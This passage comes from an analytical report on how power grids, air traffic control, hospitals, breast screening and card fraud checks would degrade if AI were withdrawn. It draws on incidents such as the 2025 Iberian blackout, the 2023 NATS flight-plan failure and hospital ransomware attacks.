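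The extra reserve is therefore well worth buying, and it may not cost much. At an assumed €10 for each MW kept ready for an hour, 2.4 GW costs €210 million a year, or about 60 cents per megawatt-hour (MWh) if the grid carries 40 GW year-round. Assuming that the error doubles is also probably too pessimistic, since the fallback would be the statistical methods forecasters used before machine learning.

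Limiting wind farms' output reduces the need for reserves, but it costs more than holding them. Errors in forecasting wind and demand are largely independent, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With a demand error of 0.8 GW and an error of 1.5 GW on 15 GW of wind, the combined error is 1.7 GW, and a reserve of three standard deviations is 5.1 GW. If capping wind at 8 GW cuts its error to 0.8 GW, the reserve drops to 3.4 GW. The operator gives up as much as 7 GW of cheap power to save 1.7 GW of reserve, which makes sense only when no more reserve is available.

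A general withdrawal would also free some capacity, because AI runs in data centres that draw on the grid, a dependency Pendleton and colleagues stress. Those data centres would have to close in stages, because on the invented grid a sudden loss of 1 GW of demand would push the frequency up as fast as the loss of a 1 GW plant pulls it down.

### Ninety seconds in Iberia

The blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut off more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal, shows where people are too slow. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European transmission operators, attributes the collapse to a combination of factors that led to a runaway rise in voltage. Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, the part of the flow that moves back and forth without doing any work. Lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. Generators can lower it by absorbing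 reactive power, as can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the network.

Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so the voltage rose when they produced less. The high voltage then made protective equipment disconnect more plants, which reduced absorption further. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's full 472-page report, gives the timing.

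| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points on the Spanish grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–18 | Plants in several regions lose another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
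| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The first large disconnection and the loss of synchronism were 22 seconds apart. Spanish controllers connected shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use. The controllers had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was low during oscillations, and had no time to reconnect them.

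Controllers had already made more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). The review adds that the software that checks whether a grid is secure often runs only every five or ten minutes, so rapid switching can outpace it. Iberdrola and Endesa, the two Spanish power companies that paid for the review, have an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator's conduct. But the official panel agrees that manual control of the reactors was too slow and recommends automating it.

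Load shedding could not prevent the collapse either. Relays disconnected customers as designed, but they respond to low frequency, a sign of too little power. Disconnecting customers lightens the load on the lines, which EPRI notes can make high voltage worse. The panel's simulations also showed that more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe, but that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade.

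None of this needed AI. A relay that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a set level follows a fixed rule, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the panel's recommended solutions as already deployable. If an order to withdraw AI also removed automatic voltage control, controllers would be left with a job that they could not do in April 2025.

Operators rebuilt the grid at human speed, fully restoring Portugal's by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's transmission system by about 04:00. Several attempts to restart regions from local plants failed, and voice links broke down at some distribution companies and power stations. The panel recommends that grid operators and key generators have at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public networks, which is consistent with the ranking in NATF's survey.

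### Load shedding in Texas

Controllers can also order load shedding themselves when they see a shortage. Local utilities then disconnect whole circuits, normally in rotation, so that each neighbourhood loses power only briefly. In February 2021 Texas came close to the limits of this method.

A severe cold spell had frozen power plants, gas wells and pipelines just as people turned up their heating. Shortly after 1 am on 15 February, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut 1,000 MW of demand, and it raised the total to 10,500 MW within about an hour. The frequency still stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes at that level, plants could have disconnected to protect their equipment and brought down the whole grid. Operators working at human speed prevented this with less than five minutes to spare.

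The cuts eventually reached 20,000 MW, about a quarter of what customers would otherwise have used, and lasted nearly three days. Many households had no power for most of that time because their utilities had no other circuits to switch off in their place. A hypothetical utility with 100 equal circuits might protect 30 that supply hospitals, water works or other critical users. It must also leave another 25 connected because they carry the relays that cut demand automatically in a frequency emergency, so only 45 can rotate. If ERCOT orders it to keep 15 circuits off, each of the 45 is dark a third of the time. If the order is for 40, each is dark eight-ninths of the time, and if it is for 45, rotation stops because all of them must stay off.

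The rationing rule also failed to protect some gas wells and compressors because their owners had never registered them as critical. Utilities cut power to these sites, which reduced the fuel reaching power plants. The Texas health department later counted 246 deaths from the storm, most from cold. A BuzzFeed News analysis of excess deaths put the toll at around 700.

AI had no important part in these events, and a better forecast would have given more warning without adding to the power supply. The case is relevant to AI withdrawal because operators with less accurate forecasts and no spare generating capacity would have to shed load more often. A rota that works for a 5 per cent cut can fail completely at 25 per cent. Utilities could prepare for larger cuts by splitting circuits, or by using smart meters to disconnect homes but not a clinic on the same street. Both are possible with conventional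 software.

### The value of lost load

How much reserve to hold depends on what a blackout costs. Economists summarise this as the value of lost load, which is the cost of an outage to customers divided by the electricity they did not receive, usually expressed per MWh. One more MW of reserve is worth keeping for an hour if it costs less than the value of lost load multiplied by the chance of needing it. If that MW costs €10 for the hour and the chance of needing it is 0.135 per cent, as it is at three standard deviations, the break-even value of lost load is about €7,400 per MWh. An operator that follows the three-deviation rule on the invented grid is implicitly assuming a value close to that.

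Researchers estimate the value by surveying customers about what they would pay to avoid an outage, or what compensation they would accept for one. The second answer is usually much higher. They also divide a country's output by its electricity use, so an economy that produces €1.5 trillion with 250 million MWh gets a value of €6,000 per MWh. This method assumes that all work stops without power and that none of it is done later. Researchers can also look at what companies spend on backup generators, although this covers only companies that bought one.

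The results vary widely. Texas used $9,000 per MWh at the time of the storm, while a 2024 study by the consultancy Brattle for ERCOT estimated roughly $35,000. At the lower figure, the loss would be $12.6 billion even if the full 20,000 MW had been off for 70 hours, which overstates the cuts. This excludes the deaths. At $10 million a life, in line with the values that US agencies use, 246 deaths would add at least $1,750 per MWh, and 700 deaths at least $5,000.

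An average also doesn't show who loses power or for how long. A fridge keeps food cold for a few hours and a house stays warm for a while, so a one-hour cut on a winter evening is mostly a nuisance. By the third day, pipes may have burst and people may be dying of cold. A planner who uses a single value of lost load would treat a one-hour cut to 70 homes as equally harmful to a 70-hour cut to one home.

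## Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers who lose a tool keep aircraft as far apart as before and handle fewer of them. They can do this because much of their traffic can wait safely at the gate, whereas emergency patients can't wait and grid controllers may have only seconds to cut demand. The minimum separation in radar-controlled airspace is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and it increases if the radar fails too. British controllers limited traffic in this way for an afternoon on 28 August 2023, and some passengers didn't get home until the weekend.

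### How one flight plan stopped the system

Before a flight, the airline files a plan with the aircraft's type, speed and route. Eurocontrol, which manages traffic flow across Europe, adds waypoints along the route and sends the plan to each country on the way. In Britain it goes to NATS, the company that controls most of the country's airspace. A NATS program called the flight-plan processor picks out the British part of the route and converts it for the computer that supplies controllers' screens. Without that data, a controller may get a radio call from an aircraft and not know where it is going.

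At 08:32 that morning, a public holiday, the processor received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the fault. The processor found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then searched for the exit point. The airline's original plan didn't list that point, so the processor tried waypoints further along the route until it reached one that the plan did list, DVL. On that part of the route DVL means Deauville in France, but the DVL in the airline's plan was Devil's Lake, North Dakota, so the flight appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it.

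The processor shut down to avoid sending controllers bad data. The backup had its own power supply and hardware but ran the same software, so it shut down too when it received the same flight plan. Both were down in less than 20 seconds. Restarting didn't help, because the plan stayed at the front of a queue and each new connection delivered it again. The on-call engineer took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS contacted the manufacturer only after four hours, and the manufacturer then found a solution within about 30 minutes.

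In tests the following year, NATS found that the processor's original 2018 software would have set the flight plan aside for a person to handle and kept running. The manufacturer had dropped the relevant check when it rewrote the software in 2021. An older version would have been a better fallback than an identical copy.

### The four-hour store

NATS always holds the next four hours of processed flight plans, but it has less time than that to fix a fault because the stored plans go out of date as aircraft change speed, height or route. Staff have to correct them by hand. The control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry, since staff normally type in only the few plans that the processor rejects. The processor handles 700 to 800 plans an hour at busy times and about 900 at the peak. Staff could enter about 60 an hour, or one every seven minutes at each terminal.

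NATS told the review that after about two hours the changes come too fast for staff to keep up, however many plans are stored. Disruption also adds changes, because airlines file new routes and times to avoid the worst of it. NATS therefore began limiting traffic well before the stored plans ran out.

| Time | Cap on flights per hour | Flight data |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | None | Automatic processing stops |
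| 11:00 | 360 | Staff update stored plans by hand |
| 12:30 | 60 | The store is about to run out |
| 13:00 | 30 | Staff rely on plans entered by hand |
| 14:27 | 30 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 15:24 | NATS starts to ease the caps | Automatic |
| 18:03 | None | Automatic |

The first cap was about three-quarters of expected traffic. The last was only half the rate at which staff could type in flight details, because they also had to enter details of aircraft already approaching Britain. The store allowed the service to stay safe while demand fell, which Edwards and Lee call graceful degradation. Most of the morning's eastbound transatlantic flights were already in the air at 08:32, so no restriction could keep them on the ground.

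### Who got to fly

Flow restrictions and ground stops are both forms of rationing. A flow restriction limits how many aircraft may enter an area each hour, while a ground stop keeps every aircraft that meets certain criteria on the ground. NATS agreed its caps with Eurocontrol, and flights then had to wait for take-off slots, but only if they were departing from Europe or neighbouring countries. NATS (2023) estimated in its preliminary report that airlines cancelled about 4 per cent of transatlantic flights. That day, 5,592 flights used UK airspace, about a quarter fewer than the 7,536 forecast. The cuts mostly affected passengers on European routes.

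Staff also let some flights depart without a slot. NATS counted 365 of them in its final investigation, though the review calls this "very much the exception". The declared caps would have admitted roughly 670 flights between 11:00 and 16:10, so the exemptions were a substantial part of the traffic.

Within the caps, airlines decided which flights to cancel, under pressure from airports. Heathrow asked them to cancel all British, Irish and European flights until 18:00, and according to the tour operator TUI, Gatwick asked for cuts of 80 per cent. During the recovery, NATS prioritised wide-body aircraft. Sorting flights by origin and aircraft size is quick and practical, but it is a poor guide to which passengers most need to travel.

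### Why the delays lasted for days

NATS estimated that over 1,500 flights were cancelled on the day, with more cancelled on the Tuesday. Another 575 flights left late, by nearly two hours on average. The regulator estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled.

By evening the airspace had spare capacity. At 20:30 NATS expected four arrivals an hour at Gatwick, where about 20 would be normal. Airlines had cancelled the evening's flights hours earlier, when nobody could tell them how long the fault would last. Aircraft and crews were also in the wrong places, and some crews had used up their permitted hours.

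Full aircraft slow the recovery further. If an airline cancels a share c of one day's flights and normally fills a share f of its seats, the time it needs to fit those passengers into empty seats is

c × f ÷ (1 − f) days

If a quarter of one day's flights are cancelled and 90 per cent of seats are normally full, rebooking the stranded passengers takes just over two days. At 95 per cent full it takes nearly five, even if every empty seat is on a route that somebody needs. The longer estimate is close to what happened, since passengers finished their rerouted journeys the following weekend.

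The review puts the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million. NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million. It told the panel that around 200 extra staff, working round the clock in the busiest seven months, could provide 80 per cent of the processor's capacity for £10.75 million a year. But it argued that typing on that scale would cause more errors and make the service less safe. The panel agreed that such a standby force was not justified. The case is closer on cost alone, because one day like 28 August cost as much as employing the extra staff for seven to nine years. If the processor were permanently unavailable, the extra staff would be well worth the money, provided that NATS could control the errors.

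### Seventeen days without Chicago's control centre

On 26 September 2014 a contractor set fire to the Chicago centre that handles high-altitude traffic over several states. The centre did not return to normal until 13 October, which gave managers time to reorganise. *FAA’s Contingency Plans and Security Protocols Were Insufficient* (2015), an audit of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes how they did it.

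The Chicago centre had an up-to-date contingency plan that met FAA rules, but the plan allowed for very little traffic and didn't cover handing airspace to other centres. In 2009 the FAA had stopped requiring plans to cover this, because earlier outages had lasted only a few hours. Staff dropped the plan and adapted one from 2008, which divided the airspace among the centres in Cleveland, Minneapolis, Kansas City and Indianapolis. A spare centre in New Jersey was no use because it still ran older software. About 180 Chicago controllers travelled to the neighbouring centres, whose staff didn't know Chicago's airspace.

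Controllers had to process flight plans by hand throughout. At Midway, the city's second airport, they radioed each pilot for the details, wrote them on a paper strip, typed them into a computer and phoned the next facility. Pilots waited 20 to 30 minutes to leave. NATCA's *CFS 2018* (2018), an account by the controllers' union, adds that aircraft bound for the main airports at first flew in at lower altitudes than usual, which limited traffic and burned more fuel.

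O'Hare, the main airport, was handling about 60 per cent of its typical traffic two days after the fire, according to Reuters' *FAA wants to restore Chicago air traffic site by mid-October* (2014). Four days after the fire it was above 91 per cent, the FAA said in a statement that AVweb published. Extra people had made up for much of the lost automation. But the airport figures overstate the recovery, because many flights that would normally have crossed the area went around it. AIN's *Chicago Bizav Traffic Moving Following ATC Center Fire* (2014) reported that eastbound flights from the West Coast often had to keep 200 nautical miles apart along a route. At a typical cruising speed of 480 knots, that is one aircraft every 25 minutes. Airlines and other aviation businesses reportedly lost more than $350 million.

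The FAA later set what amounts to an impact tolerance, aiming to restore the 30 busiest airports to 90 per cent of capacity within 24 hours and the airspace within 96 hours. If AI were withdrawn everywhere, no neighbouring centre would be better equipped to take over, but each centre's controllers would still have radar, radios and electronic flight plans, and would already know their own airspace.

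### Whether slowing down keeps people safe

NATS checked its radar, flight-data and safety records for 08:32 to 17:00 and found no safety incidents caused by the failure. This is encouraging, but incidents are rare and one day is a small sample. A rough statistical rule is that if nothing goes wrong in n flights, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in n. For 5,592 flights, that limit is about one in 1,900, or four incidents a day at normal traffic levels, so the records can't show whether the risk doubled or stayed the same.

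The way the restrictions work is better evidence, because capping traffic reduced how often controllers had to enter an unknown aircraft's details while keeping the others apart. But the caps took effect two and a half hours after the failure, so until then safety depended on the stored flight plans. Without those plans, aircraft would have kept arriving at the normal rate while controllers had hardly any data on them.

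Some controllers can also have more work even when total traffic falls. In Chicago some support facilities, such as the tower at Champaign, worked longer hours with up to four times their usual traffic. The Inspector General concluded that handling flight plans manually raised workload and the chance of errors. Managers nevertheless brought O'Hare back above 90 per cent of its usual traffic within days, while controllers were still writing strips by hand. Reducing traffic protects passengers only while managers are willing to keep it low, which would be harder in a withdrawal lasting months, with airlines losing money every day.

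### AI tools in 2026

The British flight-plan processor follows rules that programmers wrote, so an order to withdraw AI would probably leave it running. The main new AI tool in the United States is SMART, which the FAA launched over Washington, DC, on 21 September 2026. According to the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, SMART combines 200 data streams to recommend how to manage airspace and schedule flights. Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026) reports that by 12 November it covered all 22 of the country's high-altitude control centres, despite concerns in Congress about testing and oversight. SMART advises the managers who plan traffic flows, while controllers still keep the aircraft apart.

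Losing SMART now would do little harm. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) reports that it had helped reroute 180 flights since its launch, saving about 10 minutes each. That is 30 hours in just over seven weeks. If all 22 centres saved as much time as Washington, the total would be about 13 hours a day, compared with nearly 1,100 hours of delay from the British failure. The programme costs $875 million, and *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) quotes critics who say it won't solve air traffic control's bigger problems.

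The FAA presents SMART as a way to reduce delays and cancellations, not to add flights. But fewer delays would give airlines a reason to schedule more flights, and a timetable built around the tool would be too full without it. Conventional software has already had this effect in Britain. NATS staff did most flight-plan processing by hand in the late 1990s, and NATS largely automated it in 2004. By 2023 the traffic was more than ten times what staff at seven terminals could process by hand.

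Even the conventional fallback may not last. NATS plans to replace the processor in 2030, fifteen years later than it once intended. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel heard that the people who know how to maintain the present system will have retired by then. If the replacement came to depend on AI, NATS could return to the old software only if it had trained new staff to maintain it.

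## Hospitals

A hospital that loses its computers can postpone hip replacements but not stroke care. It can't keep safety constant by cutting demand, as air traffic managers do, so patients bear part of the loss. Most of the evidence comes from ransomware attacks, in which malicious software locks an organisation's systems until it pays. These attacks usually disable far more than a withdrawal of AI would. Breast screening is a closer comparison, because researchers have measured how much of radiologists' work AI does there.

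### Working on paper

Hospitals call an outage "downtime" and keep written procedures for it. Nurses and doctors switch to printed forms for notes, drug charts and test requests. Runners carry blood samples to the laboratory and bring back the results. Managers postpone operations that can wait and ask ambulance crews to take patients elsewhere. When the systems return, staff have to type in everything they wrote down. Staff at Johnson Memorial, a hospital in Indiana, had to go back to pen and paper, as GBH reported in *Cyberattacks on health care are increasing. Inside one hospital's fight to recover* (2023).

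When hospitals switch to paper, they work more slowly and lose checks that the software made without anyone noticing. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies from 13 countries. If staff missed an allergy at admission, nobody was likely to catch it on the ward. Laboratory staff received more samples with the wrong name or case number, and some cancer doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. A French hospital cancelled operations because it had lost the digital records that showed which instruments were sterile. Nurses posting on Reddit described giving patients bells and whistles after the call alarms failed. Such posts are hard to verify, but they cover problems that seldom reach medical journals.

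### Triage when patients keep arriving

In triage, staff sort patients by urgency as they arrive and treat the sickest first, so any shortage of staff time affects the people at the back of the queue.

Suppose an emergency department has 120 hours of doctors' time a day and receives 120 patients. Ten are critical and need three hours each, 50 are urgent and need one hour, and 60 have minor problems that take half an hour. The work adds up to 110 hours, so everyone gets treated. The table shows what happens if working on paper makes every case take longer.

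| Extra time per case | Hours for critical and urgent patients | Who goes untreated each day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | Nobody |
| 25 per cent | 100 | 28 of the 60 minor cases |
| 50 per cent | 120 | All 60 minor cases |
| 60 per cent | 128 | All the minor cases and 5 urgent ones |

A department that is 50 per cent slower still treats every seriously ill patient because triage postpones minor cases, so the damage is hard to see at first. Beyond that point, it has no minor cases left to postpone, and a small further delay leaves urgent patients without a doctor. Some of the postponed patients will also have become urgent by the time they return.

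Diverting ambulances gives more relief than turning away people with sprains. If the department is 50 per cent slower and sends three of its critical patients elsewhere, it frees 13.5 hours, enough for 18 minor cases. But the sickest patients then travel furthest. Straw and colleagues cite a finding that the nearest hospital not under attack was four to seven times as far, in both distance and travel time, from rural hospitals as from urban ones.

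Specialists need their own triage rules. During the attack, staff at one cancer service in the review wrote a rule that ranked patients for chemotherapy by whether an organ was about to fail and whether their pain was getting worse. Infusion visits fell by 63 per cent at first, and all outpatient visits by 41 per cent. Perez would make the ability to triage part of a hospital's minimum service, which would mean writing such rules beforehand.

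### Deaths in American hospitals

The largest study of how downtime affects patients is *Hacked to Pieces* by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026). They built a database of ransomware attacks on American health care providers from 2016 to 2021 and linked it to payment claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The database contains 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals.

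The study compared the attacked hospitals with two groups. The first was similar hospitals in the same state but in a different referral region, so that patients diverted from an attacked hospital would not distort the comparison. The second was hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later. Because these hospitals also became victims, comparing against them deals with the worry that attackers choose unusual hospitals.

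The number of patients fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2026). In an earlier working paper by the same team, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, hospitals treated 26 per cent fewer patients who came by ambulance, and Medicare's payments for outpatient imaging fell by 44 per cent. Only unplanned admissions fell. The number of clinicians at work did not change, so each treated about a fifth fewer patients than usual. This gives a rough value of r, the rate at which one person clears cases, for a hospital under attack. Staff in the worst-hit hospitals were probably slower still, since the average includes many attacks that caused little or no disruption.

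The researchers measured deaths among patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, because a hospital can change whom it admits after an attack. These patients are sicker on average than people who have gone home, because sicker patients stay longer. The same is true at hospitals not under attack, so a difference-in-differences comparison cancels out this difference.

Neprash and colleagues estimate in their online appendix that the in-hospital death rate rose by 1.27 percentage points relative to one comparison group and 1.40 relative to the other. Average death rates were 3.74 and 3.64 per cent, so the risk rose by 34 to 38 per cent. Without the two largest attacks, the estimates fall only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, although the first is then significant only at the 10 per cent level.

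News reports of the study in 2024, such as SecureWorld's, gave a total of 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients. Straw and colleagues cite 69 to 76 from the published version, which is the figure to use. The working paper had estimated increases in the risk of death of 0.77 and 1.2 percentage points. Dividing each total by the matching increase gives about 5,400 patients for both versions, so the total seems to have risen because the estimated risk did, not because the researchers found more patients. Both totals leave out younger people and anyone admitted after the attack began.

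The working paper's estimate is harder to interpret because deaths in hospital rose but deaths within 30 days of discharge did not. Some of the patients may have been close to death anyway, and died on the ward because staff took longer to move them to a hospice or a nursing home. Or the 30-day figure may include so many deaths from other causes that it hides a real increase. The working paper also found larger effects among Black patients, whose risk rose by 2.2 to 2.3 points, and at hospitals with well-documented disruption. The hospital result doesn't show which explanation is right, because discharge delays would also be worst at those hospitals.

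Neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients. Neprash and colleagues found no measurable increase in deaths among people already in those hospitals. A study in Straw and colleagues' review found that, at hospitals near one under attack, the share of patients who survived a cardiac arrest outside hospital with good brain function fell from 40 to 4.5 per cent. Few such patients reach any one hospital in a month, so the size of that fall is very uncertain. The two findings are compatible, because a strained emergency department can fail a new arrival who needs treatment within minutes while patients already admitted get their usual care.

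This help depended on attacks being rare. Only about 4 per cent of American hospitals were attacked in those six years, so a working hospital was nearly always nearby.

### When the outage lasts for months

On 14 May 2021 the Health Service Executive, which runs Ireland's public health services, switched off all its computer systems to contain a cyberattack. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review, describes staff falling back on mobile phones, analogue lines, fax machines and in-person meetings. According to the technology news site The Stack, 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled services.

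Radiotherapy stopped at all five of the Executive's centres. Patients receive radiotherapy in many small doses on a fixed schedule, and a gap gives tumour cells time to multiply again. Straw and colleagues cite a report on five Irish patients whose treatment the attack interrupted. The harm to such patients may appear only years later, if a cancer returns, so no count from 2021 could include it.

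After six days the attackers released a key to unlock the data, but recovery still took four months. By mid-June staff had restored about half of the applications. Nobody had listed which clinical systems to restore first, because the Executive's emergency plans dealt with surges in patients and assumed that the computers would work. PwC concluded that the services best able to carry on were arguably those that still used paper records. PwC took this as a sign of how much modernisation Ireland needed, but it is also evidence that people cope best with methods they use every day.

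The London attack hit a single supplier, Synnovis, which tests blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors. Criminals locked its systems on 3 June 2024. NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024) is one of a series of weekly counts for the two worst-affected hospital trusts. The recovery can be roughly reconstructed from the running totals.

| Time after the attack | Outpatient appointments postponed per week | Planned procedures postponed per week |
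|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 6, average | 1,200 | 260 |
| Week 7 | 1,122 | 46 |
| Weeks 8 to 15, average | 225 | 12 |
| Week 16 | 6 | 5 |

Surgery recovered quickly, but outpatient care was hardly better in the seventh week than in the first six. Managers seem to have used scarce laboratory capacity on patients who needed operations. Other hospitals helped with the testing. In September, NHS England was still appealing for donors with type O blood, which doctors can give to most patients when they can't match blood quickly. The two trusts postponed 10,152 appointments and 1,710 procedures in all, and Synnovis did not fully restore its services until December.

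Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack* reports nearly 600 safety incidents linked to the attack, of which 170 involved harm to a patient and two were severe. Hospitals also delayed 1,100 cancer treatments. King's College Hospital confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to one death, according to Digital Health's *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025). The London counts of harm are probably too low, because they include only cases that someone noticed, reported and traced to the attack. The American researchers identified deaths by comparing thousands of patients, most of whom no doctor would have singled out.

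The backlog from an outage can take longer to clear than the outage lasted. If a hospital that normally does 1,000 planned operations a week can do 800 during an outage and 1,100 afterwards, each week of outage takes two weeks to make up, so a six-month outage would take a year. If the loss were permanent, managers would have to decide which operations to stop offering.

Most wards would lose much less if only AI were withdrawn, and doctors would probably slow by far less than a fifth. The danger is mainly in departments where AI has taken over much of the work.

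### Reading mammograms without AI

In breast screening, radiologists look for early cancer on X-rays called mammograms. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each one. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard method or one that used AI. The AI sorted the mammograms into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

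Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other, a cut of 44.2 per cent. Going back would raise the work by much more than 44 per cent, because the starting point is now the smaller number:

109,692 ÷ 61,248 = 1.79

A programme that had adapted to the AI would therefore need 79 per cent more reading without it. Radiologists have probably also filled the hours that AI saved. AJMC, a medical news publication, quotes Gommers, who led the final analysis of the trial, as saying that the technology could free radiologists for other clinical tasks. If they have taken on those tasks, moving them back to mammograms would lengthen the queue for that other work.

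Screening managers would have three main choices. The table assumes a programme with just enough reading time for the AI method, about 1.15 readings per woman. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the Swedish screening interval as 18 months to two years for most women.

| Choice | What it would take | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More readers | 18 full-time readers for every 10 | Years of training, or radiologists taken from other patients |
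| Longer intervals | An invitation every 32 to 43 months | More time for cancers to grow between screenings |
| One reader | One reading for every woman, and a second for about 15 per cent | Cancers that only a second reader would have found |

The single-reader option is the only one a programme could adopt immediately. Managers would need a simple criterion, such as dense breast tissue or a family history of cancer, to pick the 15 per cent that the AI used to choose. A mixture of single and double reading might do less harm. If radiologists read half the mammograms once and half twice, a two-year interval would stretch to about 31 months. Britain already invites women only every three years, so this would still be a recognisable screening programme.

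Breast screening would also miss more cancers without AI. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for two years to find interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of all cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for two readers without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women.

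The benefit to patients is less certain than those percentages suggest. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 and 93 cancers in groups of about 53,000. Combined with the detection rates, these numbers imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The AI group therefore had some 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, and the second difference could be due to chance. Without AI, some of the extra cancers might have been found at a later screening or never have caused trouble. The trial was designed to test whether the AI method was meaningfully worse on interval cancers. It was not, but that does not show that returning to two readers would cause more deaths.

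### The loss of skill

The 73.8 per cent came from radiologists who had mostly trained and worked without AI. Radiologists who have used AI for ten years may do worse, and so may younger ones who have never worked without it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could become cancerous. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious spots on the screen. They compared examinations that doctors did without AI before its introduction with those they did without it in the months after. Doctors found growths in a smaller share of patients in the later period, which suggested that a few months of using AI had made them worse at finding growths without it.

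Other explanations are possible because the researchers did not randomly assign clinics to get the AI and had no comparison group of clinics without it over the same months. If the later patients were younger or healthier, there would have been fewer growths to find. Doctors doing more examinations a day might also have missed more growths, whatever tools they used. Adjusting for patients' age and sex helps with the first problem but not the second. A stronger study would randomly choose which clinics got the AI, then take it away from some of them and follow the doctors for a year.

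The harm from withdrawing AI also depends on what the doctors lost. A doctor used to seeing a box around every growth may look less carefully when no box appears. That habit could fade after a few weeks of practice without AI, so the harm would be temporary. Doctors who have lost the ability to recognise subtle growths, or never acquired it, would need retraining, and there may be few colleagues left who can teach them. The Polish comparison can't distinguish these possibilities, because the doctors went on using AI for other patients throughout.

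Hospitals have also handed over judgement to ordinary software. According to a paper on intensive care cited by Straw and colleagues, staff often leave dose calculations and the interpretation of trends to computers, which raises the risk of drug errors during downtime. Nurses who have never calculated an infusion rate by hand do not have that skill to fall back on.

The losses in screening would compound. Suppose one reader finds nine-tenths of the cancers that two would find, and that years of using AI have cost readers another tenth of their detection rate. Both figures are assumptions, but the result is instructive:

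73.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 59.8 per cent

Of the roughly 355 cancers in the group without AI, screening would find about 212, compared with 262 under the old system of two readers. The programme would have returned to its old method in name, but with fewer and less practised readers, and the women would get a worse service than they had before AI.

Maintaining the skill takes much less effort than rebuilding it. A programme could send a random tenth of its mammograms to two radiologists working without AI. The rest would still average about 1.15 readings each, so the total reading work would rise by about 7 per cent. Radiologists would stay in practice, and managers could see each year how many cancers they find without AI and notice any decline before having to depend on them.

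## Card payments and fraud screening

Human analysts could not check every card payment, however many a bank hired, because the bank has to answer in a fraction of a second while the shopper waits at the till. This differs from breast screening, where a programme with enough radiologists could go back to reading every mammogram without AI. A bank without AI would have to rely on fixed rules, which catch less fraud. It could make up some of the difference by capping what a stolen card can buy and by holding suspicious transfers until somebody can ask about them.

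### How a bank approves a payment

When a customer inserts a card, the shop's terminal reads the account number from the chip and sends it to the acquirer, the company that handles the shop's card payments. The acquirer sends a request to a card network such as Visa, which forwards it to the issuer, the bank that supplied the card. The issuer approves or declines the payment and sends its answer back by the same route. If it approves, it transfers the money later.

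Most of the issuer's checks, such as comparing the payment with the customer's balance and spending limit, need no AI. The issuer also estimates the chance that the payment is fraudulent. A fixed rule might decline a card used in shops on two continents within an hour, or block the fifth online purchase in ten minutes. A machine-learning model combines many details, such as the amount, the shop, the time of day and the customer's earlier purchases, into a single score. If the score is too high, the issuer declines the payment or asks for further proof, often a passcode sent by text message.

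The model can treat each customer differently, whereas a fixed rule usually applies the same threshold to everyone. Buying £400 headphones at three in the morning may be normal for one customer and alarming for another. If the threshold is low, the bank declines thousands of honest payments, and if it is high, the bank misses thefts. Banks have scored card payments with neural networks, a form of machine learning, since the 1990s, so few of their staff can have run a large card business on rules alone. In Shelby's terms, the dependency is degradable only at banks that still maintain fixed rules.

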